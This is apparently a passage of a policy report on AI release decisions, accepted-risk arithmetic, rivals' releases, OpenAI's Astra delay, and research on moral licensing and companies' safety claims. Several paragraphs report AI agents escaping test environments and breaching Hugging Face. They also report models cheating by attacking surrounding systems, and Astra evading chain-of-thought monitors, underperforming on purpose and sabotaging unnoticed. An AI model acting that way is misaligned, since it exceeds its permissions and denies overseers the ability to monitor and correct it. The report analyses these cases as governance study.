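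These fixed baselines are a good choice because a model that would have counted as dangerous in 2022 still counts as dangerous after ten rivals have released something similar. The baseline can move at the next step, when a company decides how much protection a dangerous model needs. Google DeepMind may then consider what other public models can do and how well their developers protect them.

### How accepted risk can rise without anyone approving it

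In a hypothetical case, several developers make ten releases in total over a few years. Each compares its model with what is already available and accepts an increase of up to 0.2 percentage points in the yearly chance of an attack. The chance starts at 1.0%, and every release raises it by the full 0.2 points.

| Release | Yearly chance before | Yearly chance after | Added by this release | Added since the start |
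|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1st | 1.0% | 1.2% | 0.2 points | 0.2 points |
| 3rd | 1.4% | 1.6% | 0.2 points | 0.6 points |
| 5th | 1.8% | 2.0% | 0.2 points | 1.0 point |
| 10th | 2.8% | 3.0% | 0.2 points | 2.0 points |

Every developer has followed its own rule, yet the risk has tripled to 3%. Nobody decided that this level was acceptable, and perhaps nobody would have. If the developers had agreed at the start to add no more than 0.5 percentage points in total, the third release would have exceeded that limit.

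The engineers who certified the space shuttle's boosters made the same mistake when they judged each new case of damage against the damage they had already accepted. They worked on one programme, though, and could have reviewed their own records. Competing AI developers don't share records, and no single company is responsible for the total risk.

The example may overstate the problem, because it assumes that every release increases the danger and that society's defences never improve. A model that does only what a rival's model already does might add almost no danger, and one that helps scientists detect outbreaks could lower the yearly chance.

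### Whether one developer's refusal would change anything

A developer facing the tenth decision could reply that withholding its model is pointless, because the yearly chance of an attack would stay at 2.8% only until someone else released a similar model. The developer would lose its customers and the public would lose the model's benefits, in exchange for a few weeks of slightly lower risk. Google DeepMind makes a version of this argument about its own security recommendations, which it believes will be of "limited social utility" unless the whole industry follows them.

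The strength of the argument depends on how well existing models are protected. Suppose an attacker needs help from only one model and can try them all. Let q be the chance that at least one existing model will help, and p the chance that the new model's safeguards fail. If the failures are independent, the new model raises the attacker's chance of getting help by p × (1 − q).

If a rival has released an equally capable model with no safeguards, q is 1, the new model adds nothing, and the reply is correct. But if the only existing model refuses 90% of attackers and the new one would too, the new model raises an attacker's chance of getting help by 9 percentage points. With five such models, that chance is 41%, even though each developer can accurately say that its own safeguards work 90% of the time.

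Now suppose one of the five improves its safeguards so that they fail only 1% of the time, and the others do nothing. The attacker's chance falls from 41% to 35%. That is a modest improvement, but it is far from useless, so the claim that precautions work only if everyone adopts them is too strong. (In reality the same trick often defeats several models, so the failures would not be independent and the gain could be smaller.)

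Refusing to release a model can also affect what others do. A rival that planned to cite the model to justify its own release would need a different justification, and a government might take a company's warning more seriously if the company had given up revenue by acting on it. These effects are hard to measure, and a company under commercial pressure has a strong incentive to assume they are zero.

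### The clauses about rivals

Google DeepMind's framework applies the reply about rivals in a limited way. According to the framework, the marginal risk of releasing Google's model is likely to be low if other public models are "similarly capable and have few mitigations", which is the case where q is close to 1. For models that could speed up AI research or escape control, the framework does not list rivals' models among the things to consider when judging the remaining risk. This makes sense, because a model that acts against its developer's wishes is no safer just because another model does the same. But even for these models, the framework lets Google DeepMind compare its security with other developers'.

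According to Fortune, OpenAI would consider releasing even a model with a "critical risk" if a rival had already released a similar one. The Decoder adds that OpenAI may adjust its requirements only if the overall level of risk does not increase. Anthropic's Responsible Scaling Policy had a similar clause in the 2025 version that METR listed. Anthropic could lower its safeguards if a rival reached the same danger threshold without equivalent ones, but would then acknowledge the overall risk and press the US government to act.

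If applied honestly, OpenAI's condition prevents the steady climb in the table above, because it lets OpenAI add no risk, rather than up to 0.2 points. But it does not bring the risk back down. Once a careless rival has raised the yearly chance of an attack from 1% to 2%, OpenAI can treat 2% as the level it must not exceed. OpenAI also estimates its own effect on the risk, and small increases in the chance of a rare disaster are hard to detect. Even with a whole fleet's flying hours to work with, the FAA could not reliably say how many pilots would respond correctly to MCAS.

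### OpenAI's delay of Astra

In August 2026, OpenAI had to apply its strictest rule for the first time. On 7 August, OpenAI (2026) announced that it could not rule out that Astra, a model it was preparing to release, had reached the Critical threshold for cyberattacks. None of its earlier models had been rated above High. A model reaches the Critical threshold if it can find and exploit unknown flaws in many well-protected systems without human help, or plan and carry out new kinds of attack when given only a goal.

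According to *OpenAI slows Astra over critical cyber risk* (Constantin, 2026), OpenAI's AI agents had recently escaped their test environments at least three times in three weeks and had once broken into Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models. OpenAI had deliberately lowered the safeguards for those tests, and Astra was not involved. Jakub Pachocki, OpenAI's chief scientist, said the company had not monitored the model that escaped because it had underestimated what the model could do (Constantin, 2026, *OpenAI is rewriting its safety rules after the Hugging Face breach*).

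OpenAI's *Pacing model development in an era of cyber-critical capabilities* (2026) describes a two-week pause in one kind of training for its latest models and a longer hold on its largest planned training run. New monitoring added roughly 20% to the computing needed to run the models it covered. OpenAI wrote that stronger security had caused "great cost and delays to frontier research". Constantin thought this might be the first time a leading laboratory had slowed down because of what its own AI could do.

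Whether OpenAI followed the letter of its framework is debatable. The framework calls for OpenAI to halt further development until it has specified safeguards that meet the Critical standard. On 7 August OpenAI paused only the Astra work that did not yet meet its new security controls. It could argue that it had specified the necessary controls that day, so the rest of the work could continue. On that reading, the halt lasts only until OpenAI specifies its safeguards, and OpenAI decides whether they are good enough. On 18 August OpenAI said it would also revise the framework because its newer models needed a broader approach.

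On 7 August, OpenAI wrote that models like Astra should help defenders find and fix security flaws before attackers use them, and it cited this as the benefit of eventually releasing Astra. Sam Altman said OpenAI had never thought limiting the best models to a few people was a good strategy, but that it needed more time because of Astra's hacking ability, according to the Chinese news site 凤凰网's *OpenAI：因网络安全风险，延缓Astra模型发布* (2026).

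Anthropic had been more restrictive a few months earlier. It announced its Claude Mythos Preview model in April 2026 but gave it only to selected organizations, so they could look for flaws in important software before such abilities became common. Both companies cited the benefit to defenders, Anthropic to justify giving some of them a head start and OpenAI to justify wide access. A head start protects software whose makers are in the selected group. Wide access would help a small hospital or a volunteer programmer, but it would also help any attacker who got past the safeguards.

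### The restricted release

OpenAI released the model as GPT-6 Astra on 3 September, 27 days after its first warning. Two days before the release, OpenAI's *Path to Astra* (2026) had confirmed that Astra met the Critical threshold. In one test, Astra broke out of a well-protected web browser and ran commands on the computer hosting it. OpenAI nevertheless concluded that its safeguards now sufficiently minimized the risk of severe harm.

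Most users would get the model without its most advanced hacking abilities. OpenAI gave those abilities to a small group of testers and planned to extend them to defenders through an access programme called Daybreak Blue. With this approach, which is similar to a drug regulator approving a medicine for particular patients, a developer doesn't have to choose between releasing a model to everyone and delaying it.

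OpenAI acknowledged that the restriction had drawbacks. Axios' *OpenAI to limit access to Astra's most powerful cyber tools* (2026) notes that the limits would also stop some agencies and businesses from finding weaknesses in their own systems. OpenAI warned that its checks might interrupt work with no obvious connection to security and would cause more friction at launch than it ultimately wanted. Both restricting and allowing access had security benefits, and OpenAI gave up some of the benefits of access to reduce misuse.

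The evidence that the safeguards had improved is fairly strong. In tests designed to trick the models into giving forbidden help with hacking, Astra refused 91.5% of requests, compared with 59% for its predecessor, GPT-5.6 Sol. An 8.5% failure rate still leaves a determined attacker a good chance of getting past the refusals. If ten attempts were independent, the chance that at least one would succeed would be about 59%. OpenAI also has other defences, including software that looks for signs of misuse and staff who investigate suspicious accounts, so an attacker who gets past the refusals could still be stopped.

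OpenAI also tested whether Astra would do what the agents in the Hugging Face breach had done. It gave the models very hard hacking tasks and left them a tempting way to cheat by attacking the surrounding systems. Without its usual safeguards, GPT-5.6 Sol tried to cheat in 56% of the tests, and Astra never did.

OpenAI's *Safety overview* (2026) reported that Astra was harder to monitor than its predecessor. OpenAI's monitors read the model's *chain of thought*, the reasoning it writes out before acting, and Astra had more control over what it wrote there. When testers told it to evade the monitors, it could deliberately do badly on a test without being caught. It could also sometimes carry out sabotage unnoticed.

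OpenAI gave reasons for releasing Astra anyway. The evasion had appeared mainly when testers asked for it, and Astra broke safety restrictions less often than GPT-5.6 Sol. In a simulation of more than 54,000 of OpenAI's own coding tasks, monitors flagged serious misbehaviour about half as often. But a comparison with the previous model can mislead when the new one is much more capable. If Astra misbehaved half as often but each incident could do three times as much damage, the expected harm would be 50% higher. And if Astra is better at hiding misbehaviour, fewer flags are weaker evidence that it misbehaves less.

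Astra's release does not clearly meet the three-part test. OpenAI knew of the danger and cited a benefit, but it spent money and time on the available fixes instead of dismissing them. The drop in monitorability is the weak point in OpenAI's defense. OpenAI published the problem and promised to keep investigating it, which is more than Merck did with its Alzheimer's data. But it did not publish a comparison between releasing Astra in September and waiting until it could monitor the model as well as its predecessor. If nobody knew how to fix the problem, waiting might have achieved little. Internal records could show whether anyone at OpenAI considered waiting.

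### What the EU code and California's law ask for

California's Transparency in Frontier AI Act (SB 53) and the European Union's AI Act now make some of these practices mandatory for developers of the most capable models. The EU also has a code of practice that describes how developers can manage the most serious risks. OpenAI (2026) published a separate document in May explaining how it meets these requirements, and said the Preparedness Framework remained the foundation of its approach.

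OpenAI's separate *Frontier Governance Framework* covers smaller disasters than the Preparedness Framework. It includes the risk that a model will materially contribute to more than 50 deaths, or to $1 billion of damage, in a single incident. A cyberattack that killed 200 people would meet that threshold but fall well short of the thousands of deaths or serious injuries that the Preparedness Framework covers.

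According to OpenAI, California's law calls for a document explaining how a developer assesses and reduces catastrophic risks, and the EU code calls for a public summary of the developer's safety and security framework. A template by METR (2025), drawn mainly from the EU code, makes "risk acceptance determination" a separate step after risk analysis. Nothing in OpenAI's account suggests that Californian or European officials have set a numerical limit on acceptable risk. The company sets the level and must explain how it applies it.

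OpenAI's procedure for accepting risk has no clause about benefits. OpenAI considers how likely and how large a harm would be, whether the safeguards are good enough, and how much margin to leave for error. If the remaining risk is too high, OpenAI adds more protection before deploying the model. It also treats a model as having crossed a threshold when it can't rule out that the model has done so, as with Astra in August.

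So a company following this procedure could not officially defend an unacceptable risk by pointing to the model's benefits. It could still set the acceptable level higher because it expects large benefits, and outsiders might not know. The European system also leaves room for comparisons with other models, since METR's template has a heading for "similarly safe or safer models". Such a comparison saves unnecessary work if someone has properly assessed the other model, but comparing with whatever a rival has just released brings back the problem of the ten releases.

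The requirement to write down reasons may be the most useful. OpenAI says it documents why it considers a model's risks acceptable and what foreseeable conditions would invalidate that justification. GM's engineers never had to write down what would change their minds about a stalling car. A note such as "unless the airbags also fail" would have given the next investigator something to check.

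## Whether belief in a good mission makes people tolerate harm

Release rules at an AI company leave someone to judge how much risk is acceptable, and that person may sincerely believe the work will benefit all of humanity, as company mission statements promise. Psychologists have proposed several ways such a belief could make people more tolerant of harm. The best known, moral licensing, has held up poorly in recent replications.

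### How a belief in doing good could excuse harm

*Moral licensing* is the hypothesis that doing good makes people more willing to do or tolerate wrong afterwards. An engineer who has spent a month making a chatbot safer for children might feel entitled to ignore a different problem. If licensing happens in companies, lapses should tend to follow good deeds, even when the deeds are unrelated to the harm.

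The psychologist Albert Bandura used the term *moral disengagement* for the ways people avoid applying their moral standards to their own conduct. *Moral Disengagement in the Perpetration of Inhumanities* (1999) describes several, including justifying a harm by the worthy end it serves, comparing it with something worse, giving it a milder name and blaming the victim. At a company with a mission, staff who disengage would admit that a harm exists but answer any objection by citing the mission or a more reckless rival.

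In *motivated reasoning*, people demand more evidence for conclusions they dislike than for conclusions they like. In a 1987 experiment by Ziva Kunda, people read an article claiming that caffeine was dangerous for women. Women who drank a lot of coffee were less convinced than women who drank little, but only when the article described the danger as serious. Among men, coffee drinking made no difference. Staff who reason this way about their product might accept a welcome result at once but ask for a second study of a worrying one. They would doubt that the harm was real, so they would not see themselves as tolerating it.

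Merck's staff, who explained away heart attacks among patients taking Vioxx, fit that last description best, though the drug's profits also gave them a reason to doubt bad news. Belief in the mission and a large shareholding usually push people toward the same decisions, so a company's records will rarely show which one was responsible.

### What happened to the evidence for moral licensing

Monin and Miller (2001) reported the experiments that started this research in *Moral Credentials and the Expression of Prejudice*. In one, participants who first had the chance to disagree with blatantly sexist statements were later more willing than others to favour a man for a stereotypically male job. In another, participants who had been able to pick a woman or an African American for one job were then more willing to reject a candidate from the same group for a second job stereotypically associated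 with men or white people.

*A meta-analytic review of moral licensing* (Blanken, van de Ven and Zeelenberg, 2015) combined dozens of such experiments into one estimate. The effect had a *Cohen's d* of 0.31, where *d* is the difference between two groups' averages divided by the typical spread of individual scores. At that size, a person who has just done something good will behave worse than a person who hasn't in about 59% of randomly chosen pairs, compared with 50% if there were no effect.

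The 91 studies that Blanken and colleagues analyzed had an average of 81 participants each. A study needs about 330 participants to have an 80% chance of detecting an effect of 0.31, and one with 81 will miss it more than two times in three. If journals mostly publish studies that find an effect, the published average will be too high. Blanken and colleagues did find larger effects in published studies than in unpublished ones.

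Kuper and Bott (2019), in *Has the evidence for moral licensing been inflated by publication bias?*, used two methods to try to correct for publication bias. The first plots each study's result against its precision and extrapolates to a perfectly precise study. The second estimates how likely studies without significant results were to enter the dataset, and adjusts the average effect to compensate. Kuper and Bott thought the first method might underestimate the effect and the second might overestimate it.

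Other researchers repeated the original experiments with many more people. Xiao, Li and colleagues reran Monin and Miller's hiring experiment online in *Licensing via Credentials* (2024), following a plan that reviewers had approved in advance.

| Source of the estimate | Data | Effect (d) |
|---|---|---|
| Blanken and colleagues | 91 studies, 7,397 people | 0.31 |
| Kuper and Bott, no correction | 76 effects | 0.27 |
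| Kuper and Bott, extrapolation | same 76 effects | −0.05 |
| Kuper and Bott, adjustment for missing studies | same 76 effects | 0.18 |
| Replication by many laboratories (2016) | 3,134 people | 0.15 |
| Xiao and colleagues, choice between ethnic groups | 932 people | 0.02 to 0.08 |
| Xiao and colleagues, choice between men and women | 932 people | −0.50 to −0.38 |

A negative number means that people behaved better after a good deed, which psychologists call *moral consistency*.

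*Moral Licensing* (Donnelly, Mehta and colleagues, 2024) repeated 22 studies drawn at random from about 110 that could be run online, which answers the objection that replicators choose weak targets. The standard sample was two and a half times the original size. Nearly three-quarters of the original findings had shown licensing, but only 2 of 25 findings in the replications did, and one of those was marginal. Five showed consistency and the other 18 showed neither effect.

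The online replications might have failed because their participants were anonymous. In *Observation moderates the moral licensing effect*, Rotella, Jung and colleagues combined 115 experiments with 21,770 participants and grouped them by whether anyone was watching. After correction for publication bias, the effect was about zero when nobody watched and 0.51 when somebody did. They suggest that people who have shown others they are good can then behave slightly worse without losing their reputation. An anonymous person answering questions online has no such reputation to rely on.

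This would matter for companies, because people in a product meeting are always being watched. But the estimate for observed behaviour comes from only 11 results covering 546 people, and the true figure could plausibly be anywhere from zero to 0.79. It needs to be tested in a large experiment with observers before anyone relies on it.

### Studies of whole companies

*License to Ill* (Ormiston and Wong, 2013), the most often cited study of companies, compared the good works of 49 firms with their later irresponsible behaviour. The firms came from the 2002 Fortune 500 list, and all had chief executives who had received a reasonable amount of press coverage. Firms that had done more good went on to do more harm. Nealon, a university writer, puts the rate at roughly one harmful act for every five good ones. The link was stronger where the chief executive made a public display of being moral.

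Forty-nine firms is a small sample, and the firms weren't randomly assigned to do good. A company that expects trouble may start good works early to soften the criticism. Its chief executive would then also have a reason to look moral in public, so the stronger link at firms whose chief executives do this doesn't rule out that explanation.

*Social Performance Feedback and Managerial Moral Self-Regulation* is a much larger study. When firms did better on social measures than their own past or their peers' record would predict, they later did less good or more harm. Firms that fell short improved, which the study calls moral cleansing. The *Supplementary Document to “Managerial Moral Self-Regulation”* reports 7,412 observations and many checks.

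Chance would produce some of this pattern even if psychology played no part. If a firm normally scores about 70 and happens to score 80 one year, it will probably score lower the next year because the 80 was partly luck. Chance less easily explains why the pattern was weaker where short-term investors left the chief executive less freedom. The researchers also ran experiments in which thinking well of the firm raised managers' opinion of their own morality, which affected their choices.

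*Moral Licensing at the Top* (Bouwman and Indriawan, 2025) studied American firms from 2005 to 2022 whose chief executives won prestigious awards. Pollution at these firms rose by about 14% compared with similar firms. Bouwman and Indriawan interpret this as licensing, but the awards were for business success rather than good deeds. The effect was larger when more of the chief executive's pay was in shares, and the paper cites evidence that shareholders defer more to a prize-winning boss. So a chief executive with more power and a large shareholding might pollute more without feeling licensed to.

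For the experiment in *When Corporate Social Responsibility Backfires*, List and Momeni (2021) hired more than 1,500 people for a real transcription job without telling them it was a study. The workers got part of their wages in advance, so they could easily cheat by reporting that an image was unreadable (Chicago Booth describes the set-up). When the employer also did good works, 24% more workers shirked.

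List and Momeni's experiment is the closest test of working for a company with a mission, because the workers behaved worse after somebody else's good deed. But they cheated their employer rather than harming a customer. Burbano and Chiles (2018), in *Corporate Social Responsibility and Employee Misconduct*, found the opposite when they asked full-time American workers what they would do. Those who thought their employer was doing good were less inclined to lie to it because they would feel worse about it. Stated intentions are weaker evidence than behavior, though full-time workers resemble an AI company's staff more than online pieceworkers do.

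*CSR, moral licensing and organizational misconduct* applies the idea of moral licensing to Volkswagen, which advertised its efforts to make cleaner cars before its emissions fraud came out, and to Enron, whose chief executive was a leading philanthropist. These cases illustrate the theory but don't test it, because the many companies that give to charity and never commit fraud rarely become case studies.

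### One victim or a percentage

Other research suggests that people are likely to give more weight to a specific harm than to a large benefit. The *identified-victim effect* is the tendency to care more about one particular person in trouble than about a statistic. In a 2007 study, Small, Loewenstein and Slovic paid people $5 to fill in a questionnaire, then asked them to donate to Save the Children. Those who read about Rokia, a seven-year-old girl in Mali, gave $2.38 on average. Those who read figures about millions of hungry people gave $1.14, and those who read both gave $1.43.

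If a product team reacts like those donors, one badly hurt user could influence it more than a slide about millions of satisfied ones. But this effect has also shrunk in later research. Lee and Feeley combined 41 results in a 2016 meta-analysis and found a correlation of 0.05 (a d of about 0.1). When Maier, Wong and Feldman repeated the Rokia experiment with about 1,000 people in 2023, they found no effect.

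However large the effect is, it can only help users whom somebody at the company knows about. In a 2003 experiment, Small and Loewenstein found that people gave more to a stranger already picked in a draw than to one about to be picked, though they knew nothing else about either. Before a launch, every victim is like the stranger who has not been picked yet. For example, OpenAI's staff could not have known in April 2025 which users a flattering chatbot would hurt.

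Even after a launch has harmed real people, the product team sees most of them only as part of a rate. Support workers read about individual people in complaints, but executives usually see only totals, unless a user writes to the chief executive, sues, or dies in a way that makes the news. If the effect exists, it probably makes companies act late, and on the most vivid case rather than the most common one.

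Even knowing the person at risk may not be enough to make people act. A GM employee whose car shut off at 45 mph warned the company's engineers, who were colleagues, and they left the ignition switch alone. People who benefit from a product can also be identified. The story of the man who says GPT-4o talked him out of suicide is as vivid as any victim's, and a company that wants to keep selling a product will naturally tell stories like his.

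### The Bosworth memo

On 18 June 2016, Andrew Bosworth, a vice president at Facebook, posted a memo to colleagues titled "The Ugly". The day before, according to Gizmodo, 28-year-old Antonio Perkins had captured his own murder on Facebook Live, the company's video service. BuzzFeed published the memo in March 2018, and The Next Web (2018) reprinted it.

Bosworth wrote that connecting people could help someone find love or save a person close to suicide, but could also expose someone to bullies who drove them to their death. "Maybe someone dies in a terrorist attack coordinated on our tools," he wrote. "And still we connect people." He called anything that let Facebook connect more people "de facto" good. He said this justified the company's work on growth, including what he called questionable practices for importing users' contacts.

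When the memo came out, Bosworth said he had written it to provoke debate. He "didn't agree with" it even at the time, according to Fortune's *Facebook Employees Are Reportedly Deleting Controversial Internal Messages* (2018). Mark Zuckerberg, Facebook's chief executive, said that he and most people at the company had strongly disagreed with it. "We've never believed the ends justify the means," he said, adding that Facebook had since changed its mission because connecting people wasn't enough by itself.

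These explanations came after a leak, during a scandal over users' data, so they are weaker evidence than the memo itself. They may still be true. Executives do write deliberately outrageous things to start an argument, and the memo reads a little like that, since it ends every paragraph about terrible harms with the same refrain. But this kind of provocation works best when colleagues already half believe the reasoning.

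Few internal texts in this report's cases state a net-benefit claim as bluntly as Bosworth's, which is exactly the kind of justification Bandura described. Bosworth acknowledges the deaths plainly and without doubt, and justifies them with a worthy goal. However, he refers to each victim only as "someone", although one victim had been known by name the day before.

The memo's reasoning fails for the reason the worked example showed. Even if connecting people does far more good than harm, that good can't justify importing contacts in a questionable way, because Facebook could have connected people without doing so.

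The memo is weak evidence of what Facebook did. It doesn't approve a product or reject a particular fix, so it can't meet the last condition of the three-part test. It does show that a senior executive could state the argument and expect colleagues to follow it. Fortune's headline suggests that some employees then drew the same lesson GM's lawyers had drawn from the Ivey memo, and began deleting what they had written.

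### The argument that others would be worse

AI developers have a version of advantageous comparison that Facebook's memo lacked. The argument is that a careful company should keep building the most capable models, even though they are dangerous, because otherwise a less careful company will lead. William Saunders, who worked on safety at OpenAI for three years, describes the structure of this argument in *Principles for the AGI Race*. Someone takes an action that would be bad for other people and justifies it on the grounds that it raises their chance of beating a rival whose victory would be worse.

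The argument that a careful company should stay in the race can be sound. Suppose a disaster is 5% likely if the careful company leads and 10% likely if its rival does. If staying in the race makes the careful company 20 percentage points more likely to lead, staying lowers the chance of disaster by one percentage point. If those numbers were right and staying had no other effects, dropping out would do harm.

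But joining usually has other effects. If one more competitor makes everyone hurry, and hurrying adds two percentage points to the risk of disaster no matter who leads, the careful company has made disaster more likely by joining. The argument also justifies much less than people use it to justify. With the same numbers, skipping a month of safety tests to raise the company's chance of leading by one percentage point would lower the risk by only 0.05 points, so it is worthwhile only if the tests would have lowered the risk by less than that.

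People who believe the world is better off because their company builds AI are badly placed to test that belief, since nobody can observe what would have happened if the company had stayed out. Several companies can each believe they are the most careful, but at most one of them is right. Evidence of danger, which would normally count against a product, strengthens the belief because it seems to matter more that the right people build the technology. Employees also have a personal incentive to accept the argument, since doing so lets them keep interesting, very well-paid jobs.

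Saunders proposes ways to make the case for racing testable. A company that is racing should write down in advance what would make it stop, such as a comfortable lead or a rival that has become more responsible. It should check how close its rivals really are, since a competitor that has been copying its work may be unable to overtake it. It should also seriously try to negotiate, and estimate how much worse a rival's victory would be than its own.

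His example is the Manhattan Project, which built the first atomic bombs. Many scientists joined because they feared Hitler would get one first, which was a good reason. Joseph Rotblat resigned once it was clear that Hitler would not, but most of his colleagues carried on.

Saunders writes that he saw no serious attempt at OpenAI to follow such principles, though he gives partial credit to one alternative that led to nothing and to a clause about helping another project. He also writes that the first draft of the Preparedness Framework did not rule out releasing a model with "Critical" risk. In a discussion of the draft, a senior executive asked, in effect, whether staff couldn't imagine wanting to release one. Saunders and several others argued for a commitment not to release such models unless the risk could be reduced, and OpenAI adopted it.

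Saunders left unhappy with OpenAI's leadership, and this is his recollection of a private meeting. If it is accurate, someone senior was willing to consider that good judgment could justify a model the company rated as a danger to humanity. In his account, staff who presumably shared the mission also used it to argue for a stricter rule.

### How far the laboratory findings carry over

Most licensing experiments involve one person who does a small good deed and makes a small choice a few minutes later. A release decision involves dozens of people over weeks, with money at stake and colleagues whose job is to object. The good that an AI developer believes in may also be years away. Bouwman and Indriawan cite experiments in which expecting to choose something virtuous later made people more indulgent now. Those experiments are closer to the developer's situation, but the literature they belong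 to has replicated poorly.

The theory doesn't clearly predict whether a mission makes people more or less tolerant of harm. According to Mullen and Monin (2016), in *Consistency Versus Licensing Effects of Past Moral Behavior*, people who have done a good deed tend to keep acting morally when they think about how it connects to their values, and to feel licensed to act less morally when they think concretely about what they did. Staff might therefore become more careful if their company constantly talks about its values, but less careful if it keeps a running count of lives saved. No experiment with AI developers has tested either possibility.

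Moral licensing is therefore too uncertain to explain any company's decision, and calling a scandal "licensing" adds nothing to a description of it. Moral disengagement is useful for describing arguments like Bosworth's, but a justification can follow a decision as easily as cause it. Of the three, motivated reasoning applies best to companies. People can engage in it without feeling they have earned a lapse, and it is strongest when the evidence is ambiguous and the reader has a stake in the answer, as was the case at Merck.

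It is also the easiest to address. Saunders suggests that a company should examine a product's benefits as rigorously as its risks, and have people with no stake in the outcome review the comparison. This would help whether staff were biased by the mission or by their shares.

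## What AI companies' public statements show about their decisions

Outsiders can read what the people who approve AI releases tell senators, customers and job applicants, but they cannot see how much belief in a mission influences those people. Such statements are the weakest evidence of how a company makes decisions, but for most AI developers little else is public.

### What the claims assert

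To check a claim that a technology does more good than harm, a reader needs a number, a baseline and some measure of the harm. Waymo's crash figures include all three, and so do Tesla's, though Tesla's baseline is poor. Claims about general-purpose AI usually leave out at least one of the three.

In May 2023 Sam Altman told a US Senate committee that the benefits of the tools OpenAI had deployed so far "vastly outweigh the risks". *What is Safety?* (De, Lima and Zou, 2026) points out that he was urging Congress to regulate AI at the time. "Vastly" implies a ratio, but Altman gave no figure or baseline. He also compared benefits that had already happened with risks, which are harms that may come later or never. His claim covered only tools already deployed, so it couldn't help anyone decide about the next one.

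OpenAI made a similar claim in its November 2026 memo, *People must remain in control of the future*. Altman and his co-founder Greg Brockman write that AI is already speeding up scientific discovery and helping to find treatments for diseases. They call it "imperative to continue building smarter AI", though they also ask for limits on how capable AI becomes relative to people. They put no numbers on the benefits.

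Dario Amodei, the chief executive of Anthropic, has been more specific about benefits that haven't arrived yet. His October 2024 essay, *Machines of Loving Grace*, describes what might happen in the five to ten years after AI becomes smarter than a Nobel Prize winner in most fields. He estimates that about one major discovery a year, such as a new gene-editing technique, drives more than half of progress in biology. Many of these discoveries could have come sooner. Scientists had known since the 1980s about the bacterial immune system behind CRISPR, but took another 25 years to realize it could be used to edit genes. He therefore thinks a large supply of talented researchers, human or artificial, could make such discoveries at least ten times as often, producing about as many in ten years as a century does now.

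Dario Amodei's essay "Machines of Loving Grace" puts a number on the benefits of AI and gives a baseline to compare it with. It doesn't estimate harms, because Amodei is describing a world in which "everything goes right", and he admits that the details are guesses. This is a legitimate subject for an essay, but nobody can calculate a net benefit from it without adding the chance that things go wrong.

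Even then, a larger benefit does not necessarily strengthen the case against delay. Suppose AI has a 90% chance of going well and would bring no benefits if it went badly. A 90-day delay for extra safety work would lose about 1% of the benefits over the next 25 years, so it is worthwhile if it raises the chance of success by more than about 0.9 percentage points. That threshold is the same whether AI would cure one disease or all of them, because a larger benefit increases the loss from delay and the loss from failure in the same proportion. If failure also killed people, a smaller improvement would justify the delay.

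Amodei says he seldom talks about AI's benefits because market forces seem to make many of them inevitable, whereas people's choices can change the risks a great deal. If he is right, most of the cures would come without Anthropic, and the company can't count them as its own contribution when it decides whether to take a risk.

Mission statements are harder still to check because they express an aim. Altman (2025), in *Testimony of Sam Altman*, told senators that OpenAI's mission is to ensure that artificial general intelligence, roughly AI that matches people in many fields, "benefits all of humanity". De and colleagues quote a document in which OpenAI states that its "primary fiduciary duty" is to humanity, and an Anthropic document about ensuring a safe transition through transformative AI. Google links AI to its founding mission of organizing the world's information.

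Taken literally, "all of humanity" would be a very strict standard, similar to requiring that nobody end up worse off. OpenAI doesn't apply it that way, and a manager could cite the phrase to justify either launching a product or holding it back.

| Statement | What it asserts | Number | Baseline | Harm |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Altman to the Senate, 2023 | Benefits so far | None | None | "Risks", unmeasured |
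| OpenAI's memo, 2026 | Benefits so far | None | None | Loss of human control, unmeasured |
| *Machines of Loving Grace* | Future benefits | Key discoveries at least 10 times as frequent | Today's rate | Set aside |
| Mission statements | An aim | None | None | At most a reference to safety |

### A study of 75 company documents

De and colleagues examined how OpenAI, Google and Anthropic write about safety. By July 2025, they had searched each company's website for seven words, including "harm", "trust" and "accountability", and kept 25 relevant documents from each. Thirty-eight of the 75 documents were updates on matters such as policy changes and new committees, 28 were opinion pieces, and 9 were help pages or research documents.

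The researchers used *critical discourse analysis*, which involves interpreting how the wording of a text makes some people's authority seem natural. Two of them developed a list of codes, such as "Developer Responsibility" and "Cautious Innovation", and tried it on samples from each company. One of the two then coded the whole collection, and the team looked for patterns, including what the companies left out.

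They found that the companies describe responsibility for safety as shared among developers, users, governments and civil society. Users, for example, should avoid trusting a chatbot more than is warranted. The documents are much vaguer about accountability, meaning who must explain and answer for a harm after it happens. Google advised governments to change liability law only if thorough research showed that existing law was failing. Anthropic wanted regulation to be "as surgical as possible".

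The other main finding is that the companies present safety as a continuing experiment. OpenAI wrote that it had spent more than six months making GPT-4 safer before release, but that "there is a limit to what we can learn in a lab". De and colleagues argue that stressing how unpredictable AI is gives companies leeway for failures.

That criticism is partly fair. OpenAI's sentence is true, since nobody can foresee every use of a chatbot, but it can't excuse a problem that staff noticed beforehand, as some of OpenAI's testers did with the April 2025 update that made its chatbot flatter users. The finding on accountability is less damning. A company's lawyers would probably not let it announce in advance who will be to blame, and courts decide that question regardless of what the company publishes.

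The study has other limits. Three companies are a small sample, and a search engine's ranking determined which documents the researchers saw. The coding depended on the researchers' judgment, and they were looking for corporate power. Someone else might read an admission of uncertainty as candour. Without a comparison group, the study can't show whether AI developers are vaguer than drug companies or carmakers. It also left out individual leaders' writing, such as Amodei's essays. Its search terms were about harm and safety, so it doesn't measure how often companies claim benefits.

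De and colleagues acknowledge that they had no internal documents, so they can show how a company tends to describe safety, but not that anyone approved a product because of that description.

### How a public claim could reach a decision

A public claim might commit leaders to a position, because it is embarrassing to act against one's own words. Anthropic's work with embedded evaluators, outsiders who work inside a company with roughly the access of an employee, is some evidence of this. Amodei promised in September 2026 that Anthropic would accept such evaluators, and *We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2* (Amodei, 2026) reports that it had begun working with them by the end of November. But Anthropic may have decided to do this before he announced it, in which case the promise resulted from the decision.

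Altman's record suggests that AI executives are only loosely bound by their public positions. Fortune (2025) reported that, two years after asking Congress to regulate AI, he told a friendlier Senate hearing about competition with China that ill-considered rules must not slow American AI down. In November 2026 he was asking for shared limits again. These positions don't strictly contradict each other, since one can favour good rules and oppose bad ones, but his emphasis changed a lot.

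Commitment to a benefit claim has made people discount a harm only if they kept a product on sale, or refused a fix, because backing down would have contradicted the claim. No public record shows this at an AI developer. Boeing's promise to airlines that their pilots would not need simulator training is a closer example, but that was a specific promise to paying customers. The claim that "AI will benefit humanity" is too vague to commit anyone in the same way.

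Public claims also affect who joins a company. Amodei writes that Anthropic has recruited thousands of candidates, many of whom came because of a responsible practice it was known for. He asks them to give that reason to the companies they turned down, and says those companies then almost always become more interested in the practice. This is plausible, but he gives no figures and has a strong incentive to believe it.

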